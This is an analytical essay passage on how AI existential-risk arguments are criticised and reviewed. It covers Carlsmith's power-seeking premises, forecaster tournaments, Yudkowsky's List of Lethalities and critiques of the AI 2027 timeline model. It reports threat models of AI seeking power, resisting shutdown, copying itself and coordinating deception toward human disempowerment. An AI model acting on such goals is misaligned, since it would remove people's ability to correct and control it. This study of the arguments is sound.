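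Critics cannot yet settle disagreements like these. Across all the AI topics that Koçak and colleagues studied, the guests also left about a third of their causal premises unstated, and critics may not notice these. The language models seem to have identified the arguments fairly accurately, since two people checked 200 of them and had no reservations about 196.

No one seems to have published a count of peer-reviewed criticisms of AI risk arguments. A reasonable guess is that there are dozens rather than hundreds, mostly by philosophers. Many address a single premise, so each premise may have received only a few careful published critiques.

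### What criticism can cost

Refuting an AI risk argument probably does little for a machine learning researcher's career, which depends on other work. Specialists in existential risk have more reason to examine these arguments, but may get their funding from people who accept them.

A dispute over such funding broke out at the end of 2021. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that existing methods of studying existential risk in general, not AI risk in particular, were not fit for purpose. In the forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disagreements over the paper. She said that some people, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. She did not know whether that fear was justified.

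Cremer also reported that people had privately thanked the authors for a paper that they themselves would not have dared to write. Some had thought of the same arguments but did not want her to mention their names. *Doing EA Better* (2023), which was published anonymously, likewise claimed that many people agreed with its criticisms of effective altruism but kept quiet to protect their careers and funding. If that is right, the public record is missing objections from people who know the field well.

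Several funders replied that they welcomed criticism. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a leader of the movement, offered to help fund in-depth critiques. Another commenter wrote that anyone who had predicted trouble "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". Karnofsky later replied to *Doing EA Better* that Open Philanthropy tried not to penalize applicants for their beliefs, though he sympathized with people whose work suited only one funder.

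Other readers blamed the paper itself for the hostility. One thought most of it was a reaction to poor argument, not to the paper's conclusions. A poorly argued critique can deserve a hostile reception, but people may also hold an argument to a higher standard when they dislike its conclusion. Cremer and Kemp were on their 28th version and had consulted more than 20 reviewers.

Aaron Gertler, who had run the forum for three years, wrote the most detailed reply. He thought the senior scholars' fears were unwarranted. Open Philanthropy had steadily funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where one of the authors worked, and seemed very unlikely to stop because of one paper. The other author's institute did not appear in Open Philanthropy's list of grants, so it had no grant to lose. But he was angry that reviewers had accused the pair of bad intentions.

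Gertler had also looked for proof that funders punished critics and had never found any. He had heard many private conversations among the movement's leaders, so he might well have heard of a funder who cut off a critic. But he was less likely to hear from people who had decided not to write, especially because he was about to start work at Open Philanthropy. His search is better evidence that funders did not retaliate than that critics felt free to publish.

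Cremer later wrote that effective altruists had been kind to her since the paper appeared. She also described how much work it took to adjust its tone so that they would give it a fair hearing. The authors had stopped working with an early collaborator, Phil Torres, mainly because they wanted a different tone and content, but partly because many effective altruists discounted anything with Torres's name on it.

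Even if funders were as tolerant of criticism as they said, researchers who expected otherwise had a reason to keep their objections private. Grants specifically for criticism give them less to fear, as does paying reviewers to look for flaws. Without such arrangements, silence from specialists who depend on a few funders is weaker evidence for an argument than their expertise would suggest.

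## What commissioned reviewers and forecasters concluded

Paying people to assess a whole argument gives them a reason to keep reading after the first step that seems wrong. Several organizations have paid or recruited people to assess the case for AI risk in full.

### Six premises and twelve reviewers

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is probably the most thoroughly reviewed version of the case for AI risk. Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises and estimated how likely each was if the earlier ones were true. The argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. Multiplying the six estimates gives about a 5 percent chance that such systems will cause an existential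 catastrophe by 2070. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised that figure to more than 10 percent.

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people for reviews, and 12 agreed to publish their comments. They included Soares and others who already worked on AI risk, the philosophers Tarsney, Thorstad and David Wallace, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions) nearly the same questions. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions as a team and gave final answers in May 2023.

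| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers, lowest to highest | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65 percent | 10 to over 99 percent | 80 percent |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80 percent | 20 to 90 percent | 90 percent |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40 percent | 0.1 to 80 percent | 58 percent |
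| 4. Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent | 10 to 95 percent | 25 percent |
| 5. This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40 percent | Under 1 to 95 percent | 5 percent |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent | 50 to 98 percent | 40 percent |
| Overall | 5 percent | 0.00002 to over 77 percent | 1 percent |

The ranges for single premises exclude Soares's answers on the premises after the first, because he grouped those premises differently. They also exclude one reviewer's answer on the last premise, which may rest on a misreading.

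Thorstad gave the lowest overall estimate, about one in five million, and Soares gave the highest. Seven reviewers gave estimates below Carlsmith's 5 percent and five gave estimates above it. There was no premise that most of them thought false. The median probability for each premise was at least 50 percent, but the median overall estimate was just under 3 percent. The five-step example showed the same pattern.

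Wallace and the software engineer both put the overall risk at 2 percent, but they doubted different premises. Wallace saw only a 10 percent chance that anyone could build such systems by 2070, but a 95 percent chance of enormous damage if the first three premises held. The engineer put these chances at 90 percent and 10 percent.

Thorstad's estimate is so low mainly because he gave a probability of 0.1 percent to the claim that safe systems will be much harder to build and 0.5 percent to the claim that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power. With Carlsmith's figures for those two claims, Thorstad's overall estimate would have been 0.7 percent. He also wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, and another reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, doubted that idea as Carlsmith had stated it.

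Other objections concerned what people would do once AI systems began to misbehave. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected correction to be fairly easy unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. He thought even uncorrected systems would probably have values only slightly different from ours, and perhaps better ones. Daniel Kokotajlo gave the fifth premise a probability of 95 percent, because there are many ways to get no useful warning and he doubted that society would respond well. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares praised the report's reasoning but called its 5 percent estimate "much too low". He expected the response to be so incompetent that humanity could fail even if the technical problem were not especially hard.

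These objections don't disprove the argument, since most of them are judgments about how people and machines will behave decades from now. But they are much more specific than the remark that AI risk sounds like science fiction, because the reviewers knew which premise they were disputing and put a number on their disagreement.

Soares and Kokotajlo were among those who thought that dividing the argument into stages biases estimates downward. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44 percent, but he put the overall risk at 65 percent. Carlsmith had anticipated this objection and tried versions with fewer premises, but he pointed out that a shorter argument can make it harder to see how many things have to go wrong.

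### Where the superforecasters got off

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far more optimistic about the last three. Their medians for the first four premises multiply to about a 10 percent chance that power-seeking AI will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Carlsmith's figures give 14 percent, which is close for a question of this kind. They disagreed much more about whether damage on that scale would lead to a permanent loss of human control. Carlsmith put the chance at 40 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 5 percent.

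In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith reported moving only somewhat toward the superforecasters' views. Carlsmith did not find their written arguments very persuasive, was unsure how far to trust their numbers on such distant questions, and had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried about AI. Carlsmith also saw less reason to defer to forecasters on the last premise because it seemed largely a matter of ethics.

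Carlsmith accepted that, to be consistent, he had to worry slightly less because of the superforecasters' lower numbers, since higher ones would have been a reason to worry more. By Bayes' theorem, anyone who commissions a review and would have cited a favourable verdict as evidence for their argument has to count an unfavourable one as evidence against it, although the amount depends on how surprising each verdict would have been.

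### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the risks from various threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much, although participants had an incentive to share persuasive arguments.

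Critics of the tournament doubted that it had tested the arguments fairly. One participant noticed that people posted fewer comments as the months went on. Another had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk before, and that a few months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb it.

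Participants also predicted AI progress, and both the superforecasters and the experts badly underestimated its pace. The superforecasters expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an entry in the online reference work You On AI Field Guide, reports that a scoring in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to the benchmark results that occurred.

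This record is a good reason to discount superforecasters who dismiss AI risk because they expect powerful AI to take a long time. It is a weaker reason to discount the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises, because they already gave an 80 percent chance that the relevant systems would be feasible by 2070. They were optimistic that people would contain the damage, and a mathematics olympiad does not test whether people can do so. Still, people who underestimated how quickly AI would improve may also have underestimated what a very capable AI could do to those trying to stop it.

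### Two months of argument

The institute then designed a study to address the complaints about the tournament. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The institute found the concerned participants partly through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and expected their estimates to be above 10 percent. It paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

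All of them took part in an online forum and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks, in which each tried to summarize the other's position. The sceptics also read Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists. The sceptics thus gave the argument far more attention than most critics do.

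Over the course of the study, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. These estimates are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because the study counted only extinction or a nearly total collapse lasting a million years. It would not have counted a future in which billions of people lived permanently under the control of AI.

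Even the small changes in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them cited the unexpectedly serious response of governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. One had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. Only one cited something like an argument about the risk itself, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

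Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists matched fairly well. Both sides knew, for example, that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and that extinction would require many unlikely events. A few participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them. People can also summarize an argument accurately without being able to tell whether it is sound, as many students of Kempe's proof must have done.

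### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants and organizers collected about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates. They turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance and the median concerned participant 25 percent. If the group did conclude this, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. But sceptics did not expect to learn much from the answer, because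 they thought that conclusion so unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Several questions that look important made no difference to the median member of either group, including whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI systems adopting convergent instrumental goals. A concerned participant thought this would be too easy to demonstrate, and another said the answer would depend entirely on who was judging. The median participants in both groups also expected to change their estimates very little if AI solved novel mathematical problems. AI has since refuted the 3SUM hypothesis, but this probably would not have brought them closer together.

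Each group would have found it most informative to see people like themselves change their minds. For the sceptics, the key question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5 percent or more by 2030. For the concerned, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Giving weight to peers can be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes position has probably learned something. But if everyone waits for everyone else, a group can hold on to a mistake for a long time.

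The groups disagreed less than their estimates suggest, and mainly over timing. Both thought there was roughly a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in almost all economically relevant fields. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance of extinction or another severe harm from AI, such as the loss of half the population, and the median concerned participant gave 40 percent. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

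The disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned participants reflected a difference in what they would treat as evidence. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants began with what happened to large mammals after humans arrived. Repairing one premise of an argument will not persuade someone who doubts that any long argument about the future can establish much.

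### Sceptics chosen for their scepticism

When the institute posted its results on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers disagreed about what the sceptics' persistence showed. One argued that if careful people with good forecasting records spend many hours on a complicated argument and remain unconvinced, its supporters should trust it less. He reasoned that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to convince such people is unlikely to be an exception. He did not claim that the sceptics' figure of about one in a thousand was right.

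Another reader objected that the institute had picked these sceptics because they disagreed, so failing to convince them was very different from failing to convince randomly chosen superforecasters. The first reader conceded this, but replied that the 2022 tournament had not selected its superforecasters for scepticism, and they had not changed their views either. One of the two specialists among the sceptics joined the discussion and thought the study was still somewhat informative, because 80 hours of work could have exposed flaws in the sceptics' early thinking.

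Both sides have a point, and a rough calculation shows how much the selection matters. Suppose that a compelling argument would substantially move 30 percent of randomly chosen superforecasters but only 10 percent of those who had already heard and rejected a version of it, and that a poor argument would move nobody. A compelling argument would then have about a 2 percent chance of leaving all 11 people unmoved if they were chosen at random, and about a 31 percent chance if they had already rejected a version of it. The result would therefore be about 50 times as likely with a poor argument as with a compelling one in the random group, but only about 3 times as likely in the selected group.

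Selection also affected the other side, because the institute had recruited people who were already worried. The sceptics' 80 hours of work did not reassure them much. Anyone who treats the sceptics' firmness as evidence against the argument should also treat the concerned participants' firmness as evidence against the objections.

It is also not unusual for opponents to end an adversarial collaboration with roughly the views they began with. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers in other fields whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34 percent reported a change, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. Those researchers could usually run an experiment together, unlike the participants in a debate about the year 2100.

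### Prizes and a public poll

Prizes also pay for criticism, and they let critics volunteer instead of waiting to be invited. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for work that greatly changed its view of the danger, but FTX collapsed within weeks. Open Philanthropy ran the smaller AI Worldviews Contest in 2023 and divided $225,000 among six entries. The two top prizes, worth $50,000 each, went to an essay arguing that interest rates would be higher if financial markets expected AI to transform the world soon, and to one arguing that human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outpace its good behaviour.

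The contest shows that offering prize money can draw serious objections. But the judges said they did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and a prize for the best criticism has a winner even if every entry fails, so winning does not show that an essay refuted the argument it criticized. A contest would test an argument better if the sponsor stated its estimate beforehand and published a new one afterwards, with reasons.

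AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans, 500 of them in its main round, and showed each person one short argument that AI might threaten humanity. People estimated the probability of such a disaster before and after reading the argument. In the main round, 65 percent did not change their estimate, 20 percent raised it and 15 percent lowered it, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

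One of the 11 arguments was a decoy claiming only that AI might contribute substantially to the production of music. Respondents rated it the third most compelling. People giving such ratings may therefore judge whether a text seems reasonable, with little regard to whether it supports the conclusion. The argument that experts are worried did worst at raising people's estimates. A reader suggested this was because the text implied an expert estimate of around 5 percent, and many respondents had begun with a higher figure.

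In an earlier round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments below each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that including an objection heavily affects what people conclude from a short text. None of this is evidence about soundness, since members of the public reading for a few minutes would be unlikely to find a flaw in any of the arguments.

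### Which views this suits

The people who worked through the case for AI risk did not refute it, but as a group they did not find it compelling either. In the adversarial collaboration, participants' initial estimates predicted their final ones much better than anything that happened in between.

This fits the view that critics select themselves. Trammell predicted that most people made to hear all the arguments would remain unpersuaded, and most of the superforecasters did, at least in the sense that they kept their estimates low. If specialists agreed only because they knew the arguments, 80 hours of study should have changed the sceptics' estimates more. The specialists could still be right, because people who are slow to accept unfamiliar reasoning would also have changed their estimates little.

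The evidence gives some reason to doubt that weak criticism supports the argument. When able people were asked to criticize particular premises, they did, and much of their criticism was relevant. Weak objections from critics who volunteer them are therefore poor evidence that stronger objections don't exist.

These exercises had some features of a severe test. The reviewers had time, and Open Philanthropy published most of the reviews regardless of their conclusions. But Carlsmith acknowledged that the premises were not precise enough for a prediction market, and nobody was assigned to judge whether an objection succeeded. The updating formula has the same problem, because it assumes we already know that an argument has survived. Soares would say that Carlsmith's argument survived its reviews but that its probability estimate was too low, while Thorstad would say that two of its premises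 are almost certainly false.

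## The cost of refuting a long argument

Carlsmith numbered his premises and gave each a probability, so his reviewers could start disputing them at once. Critics of most AI risk arguments have to find the premises first, usually without pay.

### Unequal effort

An author can claim in one sentence that a capable AI will resist a shutdown. To refute the claim, a critic has to decide how capable the AI is, supply the reasons the author left out, and show that they fail. If three words in an argument each have two reasonable readings, the critic faces eight arguments, and an author who sees one refuted can say, perhaps truthfully, that he meant another. Thorstad found that "instrumental convergence" is used for three claims of different strength, and an objection to the strongest doesn't apply to the other two.

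The French economist Frédéric Bastiat complained in the 1840s that his opponents could state a half-truth in a few words, while he needed a long, dry dissertation to show what it left out. The version people now quote comes from Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer who wrote on Twitter in January 2013 that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. People call this observation Brandolini's law, but he had no data for the factor of ten.

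Refuting a long argument is sometimes easier than making it. Heawood refuted Kempe's proof with a single map, and one map would have been enough even if the proof had been a thousand pages long. But a single counterexample can refute only a claim about every case, so one well-behaved AI system would not refute the claim that AI will probably be dangerous.

A lazy objection can also take an author far longer to answer than it took the critic to make. Anyone can say in five seconds that AI risk sounds like science fiction, but a conscientious author may spend pages explaining why that doesn't settle the matter. AI systems now make objections even easier to produce, though somebody has to check them.

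### More than forty points

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) gives more than 40 numbered reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Yudkowsky wrote that he had failed several times to organize the list well, partly because each reader wanted a different point addressed first, and that he had settled for a "poorly organized list of individual rants".

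"AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" doesn't argue for some of its premises. Yudkowsky assumes that readers already accept instrumental convergence and orthogonality (the claim that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal), and he tells those who don't to find another introduction. A critic who doubts either premise has to look for the argument elsewhere and guess which version Yudkowsky would defend.

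The effect of refuting only some of an argument's points depends on how those points support its conclusion. Suppose a critic disputes 40 points and has an independent 90 percent chance of being right about each. If disaster requires all 40 to be true, the critic needs to be right only once and almost certainly will be. If any one of them would be enough for disaster, the critic has to be right about all 40, which has about a 1.5 percent chance of happening.

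Some points in Yudkowsky's list support several others. The third point is that humanity must succeed on its "first critical try", a claim Yudkowsky and Soares repeat in their book. Yudkowsky says practically all the danger comes from this requirement. The sixth is that whoever first builds a safe AGI must use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Three later points depend on the sixth: no weak system could perform such an act, the builders must therefore run a system able to kill everyone, and they cannot teach it the necessary skills through cheap, safe practice. Refuting the sixth point would weaken all three.

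Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, answered later that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He wrote his own numbered lists of agreements and disagreements instead of going through Yudkowsky's points in order, and noted that he was stating most of the disagreements without argument. That saved him a lot of work, but a reader who doubts one of those disagreements has little to check.

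Two of Christiano's disagreements concern points that others on Yudkowsky's list depend on. He accepted that there is a first critical try, but expected researchers to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and failures before it. He also thought the idea of a pivotal act was misguided, because safe AI systems could reduce the danger gradually, for example by helping with alignment research. If he is right about both, much of the list is much weaker, regardless of how many points he didn't address. But he also agreed that AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, so his answer disputes Yudkowsky's near-certainty without denying that the risk is serious.

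### Steps left out on purpose

To show how a superintelligent AI might kill everyone, Yudkowsky describes one that orders custom proteins by email and uses them to build microscopic machines. He calls this a lower bound on what such a system could do. A chemist who proved the machines would never work would refute the example, but Yudkowsky could answer that a greater intelligence would find another method.

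His example of a pivotal act, destroying all the world's graphics processors (the chips that run AI), is also a stand-in. He says he does not advocate it. He chose it because he thinks every pivotal act he knows of is too far outside acceptable public debate. Critics can attack the example, but they cannot examine the alternatives he has in mind.

There can be a good reason for such gaps. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that the most direct way to show that AI could cause extinction would be to describe in convincing detail how it would happen, but working out those details would create a danger. Clear instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb would make a better argument than speculation that an AI might invent one, but nobody should write them. When an investor complained that people who predict doom never describe it convincingly,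 Nielsen sympathized but called the vagueness "something to celebrate and preserve".

Nielsen adds that any route to extinction people can describe in detail by definition does not require superhuman intelligence. The routes critics can check most thoroughly are therefore not the ones that make superintelligence a special danger. He says these obstacles would exist whether the worry about AI was well founded or "total baloney", and he thinks the current arguments on both sides are not very good.

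Outsiders cannot tell whether an author has withheld a step or never had one. Nobody could have found a flaw in a step that nobody has seen, so its survival has a likelihood ratio of one, meaning it is no evidence that the step is sound. This problem affects only part of the case, because the premises about what goals training will produce contain no instructions for building a weapon, and authors can publish them in full.

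Even the dangerous part can be discussed to some extent. Nielsen asks whether there is a simple recipe that would let a bright teenager destroy the world in a month for $10,000. Physicists and biologists don't have to try to write such a recipe to debate whether one is likely to exist. They can then ask separately whether an AI could find it. An author who had a dangerous detail could show it to a few trusted specialists and publish their verdict.

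### A forecast with a hundred readers

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research and build a superintelligence. In one of its two endings the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. The story came with five research supplements and the code for a forecasting model. *AI 2027* reports feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on technical AI work. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

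That June, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) criticized one of the five supplements, the forecast of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The forecast's model had only about 300 lines of code, but the critique was nearly as long as the supplement and had about a dozen original graphs. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, was not an expert on AI, worked on the critique in spare time, and spent weeks sending Lifland and his colleagues questions about a single graph.

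The model extrapolated from AI systems' "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a person if an AI can do it with 80 percent reliability. It started at 15 minutes, and the first doubling took 4.5 months. About 40 percent of the probability went to a curve on which each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. titotal worked out what this implies. The doubling times form a series whose sum is finite:

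4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, the time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder was a horizon of ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 16 doublings away, and the curve reaches it in 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds would require 36 more doublings but add only eight months, compared with more than 13 years if the doubling time were constant.

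A Reddit user had already entered 15 nanoseconds into the code, and the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026. Changing that one number showed that something was odd about the curve, but titotal took much longer to explain what it was.

titotal found other problems:

- The supposedly exponential alternative also sped up over time, because the model separately assumed that AI would accelerate research.
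- The write-up described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, but the code never used the result. The forecasters had entered their own dates.
- A graph that the forecasters had publicized as their prediction did not come from the model.
- One of the arguments for accelerating growth pointed the other way, if it worked at all.
- A different curve fitted the 11 available data points about as well, but gave a time horizon of a few months in 2030 instead of an infinite one.

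titotal made a mistake too, by accusing the write-up of leaving out a figure that was in one of its tables, and apologized for it.

Other readers had already noticed some of these problems. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that Peter Johnson had pointed out problems earlier but had not written a big post about them. *The practical value of flawed models* describes another reader who tried the code, distrusted the accelerating curve and set its probability to roughly zero. This reader missed many of the other problems and did not write up just how strange the curve was.

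About a hundred people commented before publication, but their review was evidently a weak test of the model. titotal notes that some of them saw only parts of the text, and Lifland recalls that the timelines work came relatively late in the project. Perhaps only a handful read the code. The number of reviewers is a poor guide to how likely they were to catch an error unless we also know what each of them read.

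### What changed afterwards

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal and paid a $500 bounty. They agreed that the graph was misleading, withdrew the argument that worked against their conclusion, and promised to explain that their "exponential" case also accelerated. They did not accept that a forecast should leave out factors that lack good data, and they found titotal's alternative curve less plausible than their own.

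The AI 2027 forecasters also maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were "a serious possibility". A critique of the model could hardly have refuted such a modest claim, and a revised version of the model still gave it a probability of roughly 25 to 40 percent. One reader had never trusted the technical analysis much and gave weight only to the forecasters' intuitions. Another said that the model was only used to check that the scenario was consistent with existing trends, and was never the source of the forecasters' views. If so, titotal had spent weeks on a model that the conclusion did not depend on. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the critique but said it sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

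In the dispute over the model, each side left part of the other's work unanswered because answering it would have taken too long. By the time titotal published, Lifland had already released a new version with more equations, many of them not yet explained. titotal thought most of the objections still applied but lacked "the time or motivation" to study the additions. Lifland and Kokotajlo had not looked closely at titotal's section on AI speeding up research, and said they probably never would because it mostly concerned the old version.

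The forecasts changed over the following months. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives each man's median date for AGI, the year by which he thought it had a 50 percent chance of arriving.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
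| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland attributes his July 2025 move partly to corrections to the model. He has since said that titotal made some good points that led to changes, so the critique probably deserves some credit, along with Johnson's comments. Kokotajlo's reason in November was that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's human programmers then moved back from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again and estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. titotal had shown that the model was a bad reason to expect superhuman coders soon, but this did not rule out their arriving soon.

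The median date for a superhuman coder in Lifland's first model was December 2028, but he gave 2030 as his own median to allow for mistakes he did not know about. He now thinks 2030 is closer to the truth. In his later update, he still adds time for unknown mistakes, but less than before, because the new model is better tested.

The case fits Brandolini's law only in part. Three people worked full-time on *AI 2027*, which they had begun more than a year before publication, while titotal criticized a fraction of it in spare time. Producing the argument almost certainly took more effort overall than criticizing it. But the claim that each doubling would be 10 percent faster took one sentence to state and several pages of algebra and graphs to show what was wrong with it.

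If the critique took 100 hours, the $500 bounty paid only $5 an hour. In the *AXRP* interview, Lifland suggests that critics could do less work by picking the one number in the model that they think is most wrong and explaining why.

The forecasters have also had to spend time correcting careless readers. In early 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of humanity, and some implied that his group had been confident about 2027. AI Futures Project answered with a long post that traced the forecasts of Kokotajlo and a colleague back to 2018. When they published the scenario, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later.

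### When nobody replies

In March 2023 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope published a long set of objections to Yudkowsky's claims in an interview on the podcast *Bankless*. Yudkowsky commented that it was "kinda long" and asked for the strongest point so he could judge the rest by it.

Pope named two objections. He was most confident in the one about whether current AI can improve itself, but he most wanted an answer to the one about evolution. Like Barnett and colleagues, he thought evolution was too unlike AI training to support Yudkowsky's claim that training an AI toward a goal will not reliably make the AI want that goal.

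Yudkowsky answered the objection about self-improvement by saying Pope had completely misunderstood him. He said he had meant only that GPT-4 does not get smarter each time somebody runs it. Pope added the correction to his post and explained why he thought the corrected claim was also wrong. Yudkowsky had found a real misreading in the sample, but he learned little from it about the objection that mattered more to Pope.

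Yudkowsky was also surprised that anyone would criticize an unscripted podcast for beginners, and suggested choosing an item from *A List of Lethalities* instead. Pope had already done so seven months earlier, in an essay on the list's sixteenth point, which uses the comparison with evolution. That essay addressed the more careful version of the argument, but it had since received less than 5 percent as many comments as the new post got in a day.

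Readers argued over whether Yudkowsky owed Pope a fuller reply. Some said that people in AI safety often complain that critics don't engage with their ideas, and that a brusque answer to a critic who did would discourage others. Some replied that Yudkowsky had already debated Christiano and other informed critics at length, and that nobody can answer everyone. One reader proposed using a prediction market to decide which critiques he should read. Another thought Pope's real audience was the podcast's listeners, who could benefit from the objections whether or not Yudkowsky replied.

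One disappointed reader reported a slightly lower probability of doom because of Yudkowsky's response, and a slight change is about right. Suppose an author answers 30 percent of mistaken objections and 20 percent of correct ones, because he is busy and prefers arguments he can win. Silence is then only 1.14 times as likely if the objection is correct (0.8 / 0.7), and a reader who began at even odds should move to 53 percent. If the author was known to answer 90 percent of mistaken objections and only half of the correct ones, silence would be five times as likely after a correct objection and would be strong evidence for it, but few authors have time to answer that many.

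The same reasoning applies to critics. After Lifland and Kokotajlo replied, titotal put off answering most of their points until Lifland had explained the new model. Neither this delay nor Lifland and Kokotajlo's failure to examine the section on research speedups was a concession.

Readers of a paper may not hear of a rebuttal to it, even when the rebuttal is published in an academic journal. Banobi, Branch and Hilborn (2011), in *Do Rebuttals Affect Future Science?*, followed seven prominent papers that had drawn published rebuttals. Other researchers cited the originals 17 times as often as the rebuttals, and the rebuttals had no effect on the originals' annual citation counts. Of the later papers that cited an original without its rebuttal, about 95 percent accepted the original's claim uncritically. Of those that did cite a rebuttal, 8 percent presented it as agreeing with the original.

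Seven papers are a small sample, and the originals may sometimes have been right. A researcher who cites a paper usually needs it for one sentence, and looking for rebuttals to every such paper would take days. Someone who judged those seven papers by how later researchers cited them would have concluded that hardly anyone had found anything wrong with them.

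## Critics who share the author's assumptions

Some flaws never get a rebuttal because everyone qualified to write one shares the faulty assumption. As the philosopher Helen Longino explained in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), an observation supports a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions about what the observation indicates. One of her examples is the chipped stones that archaeologists find at early human sites. Researchers who thought men's hunting had driven human evolution took the stones for hunting tools, while those who gave women's gathering the main role took them for tools for digging up and preparing plants. Closer study of the stones could not have settled the disagreement.

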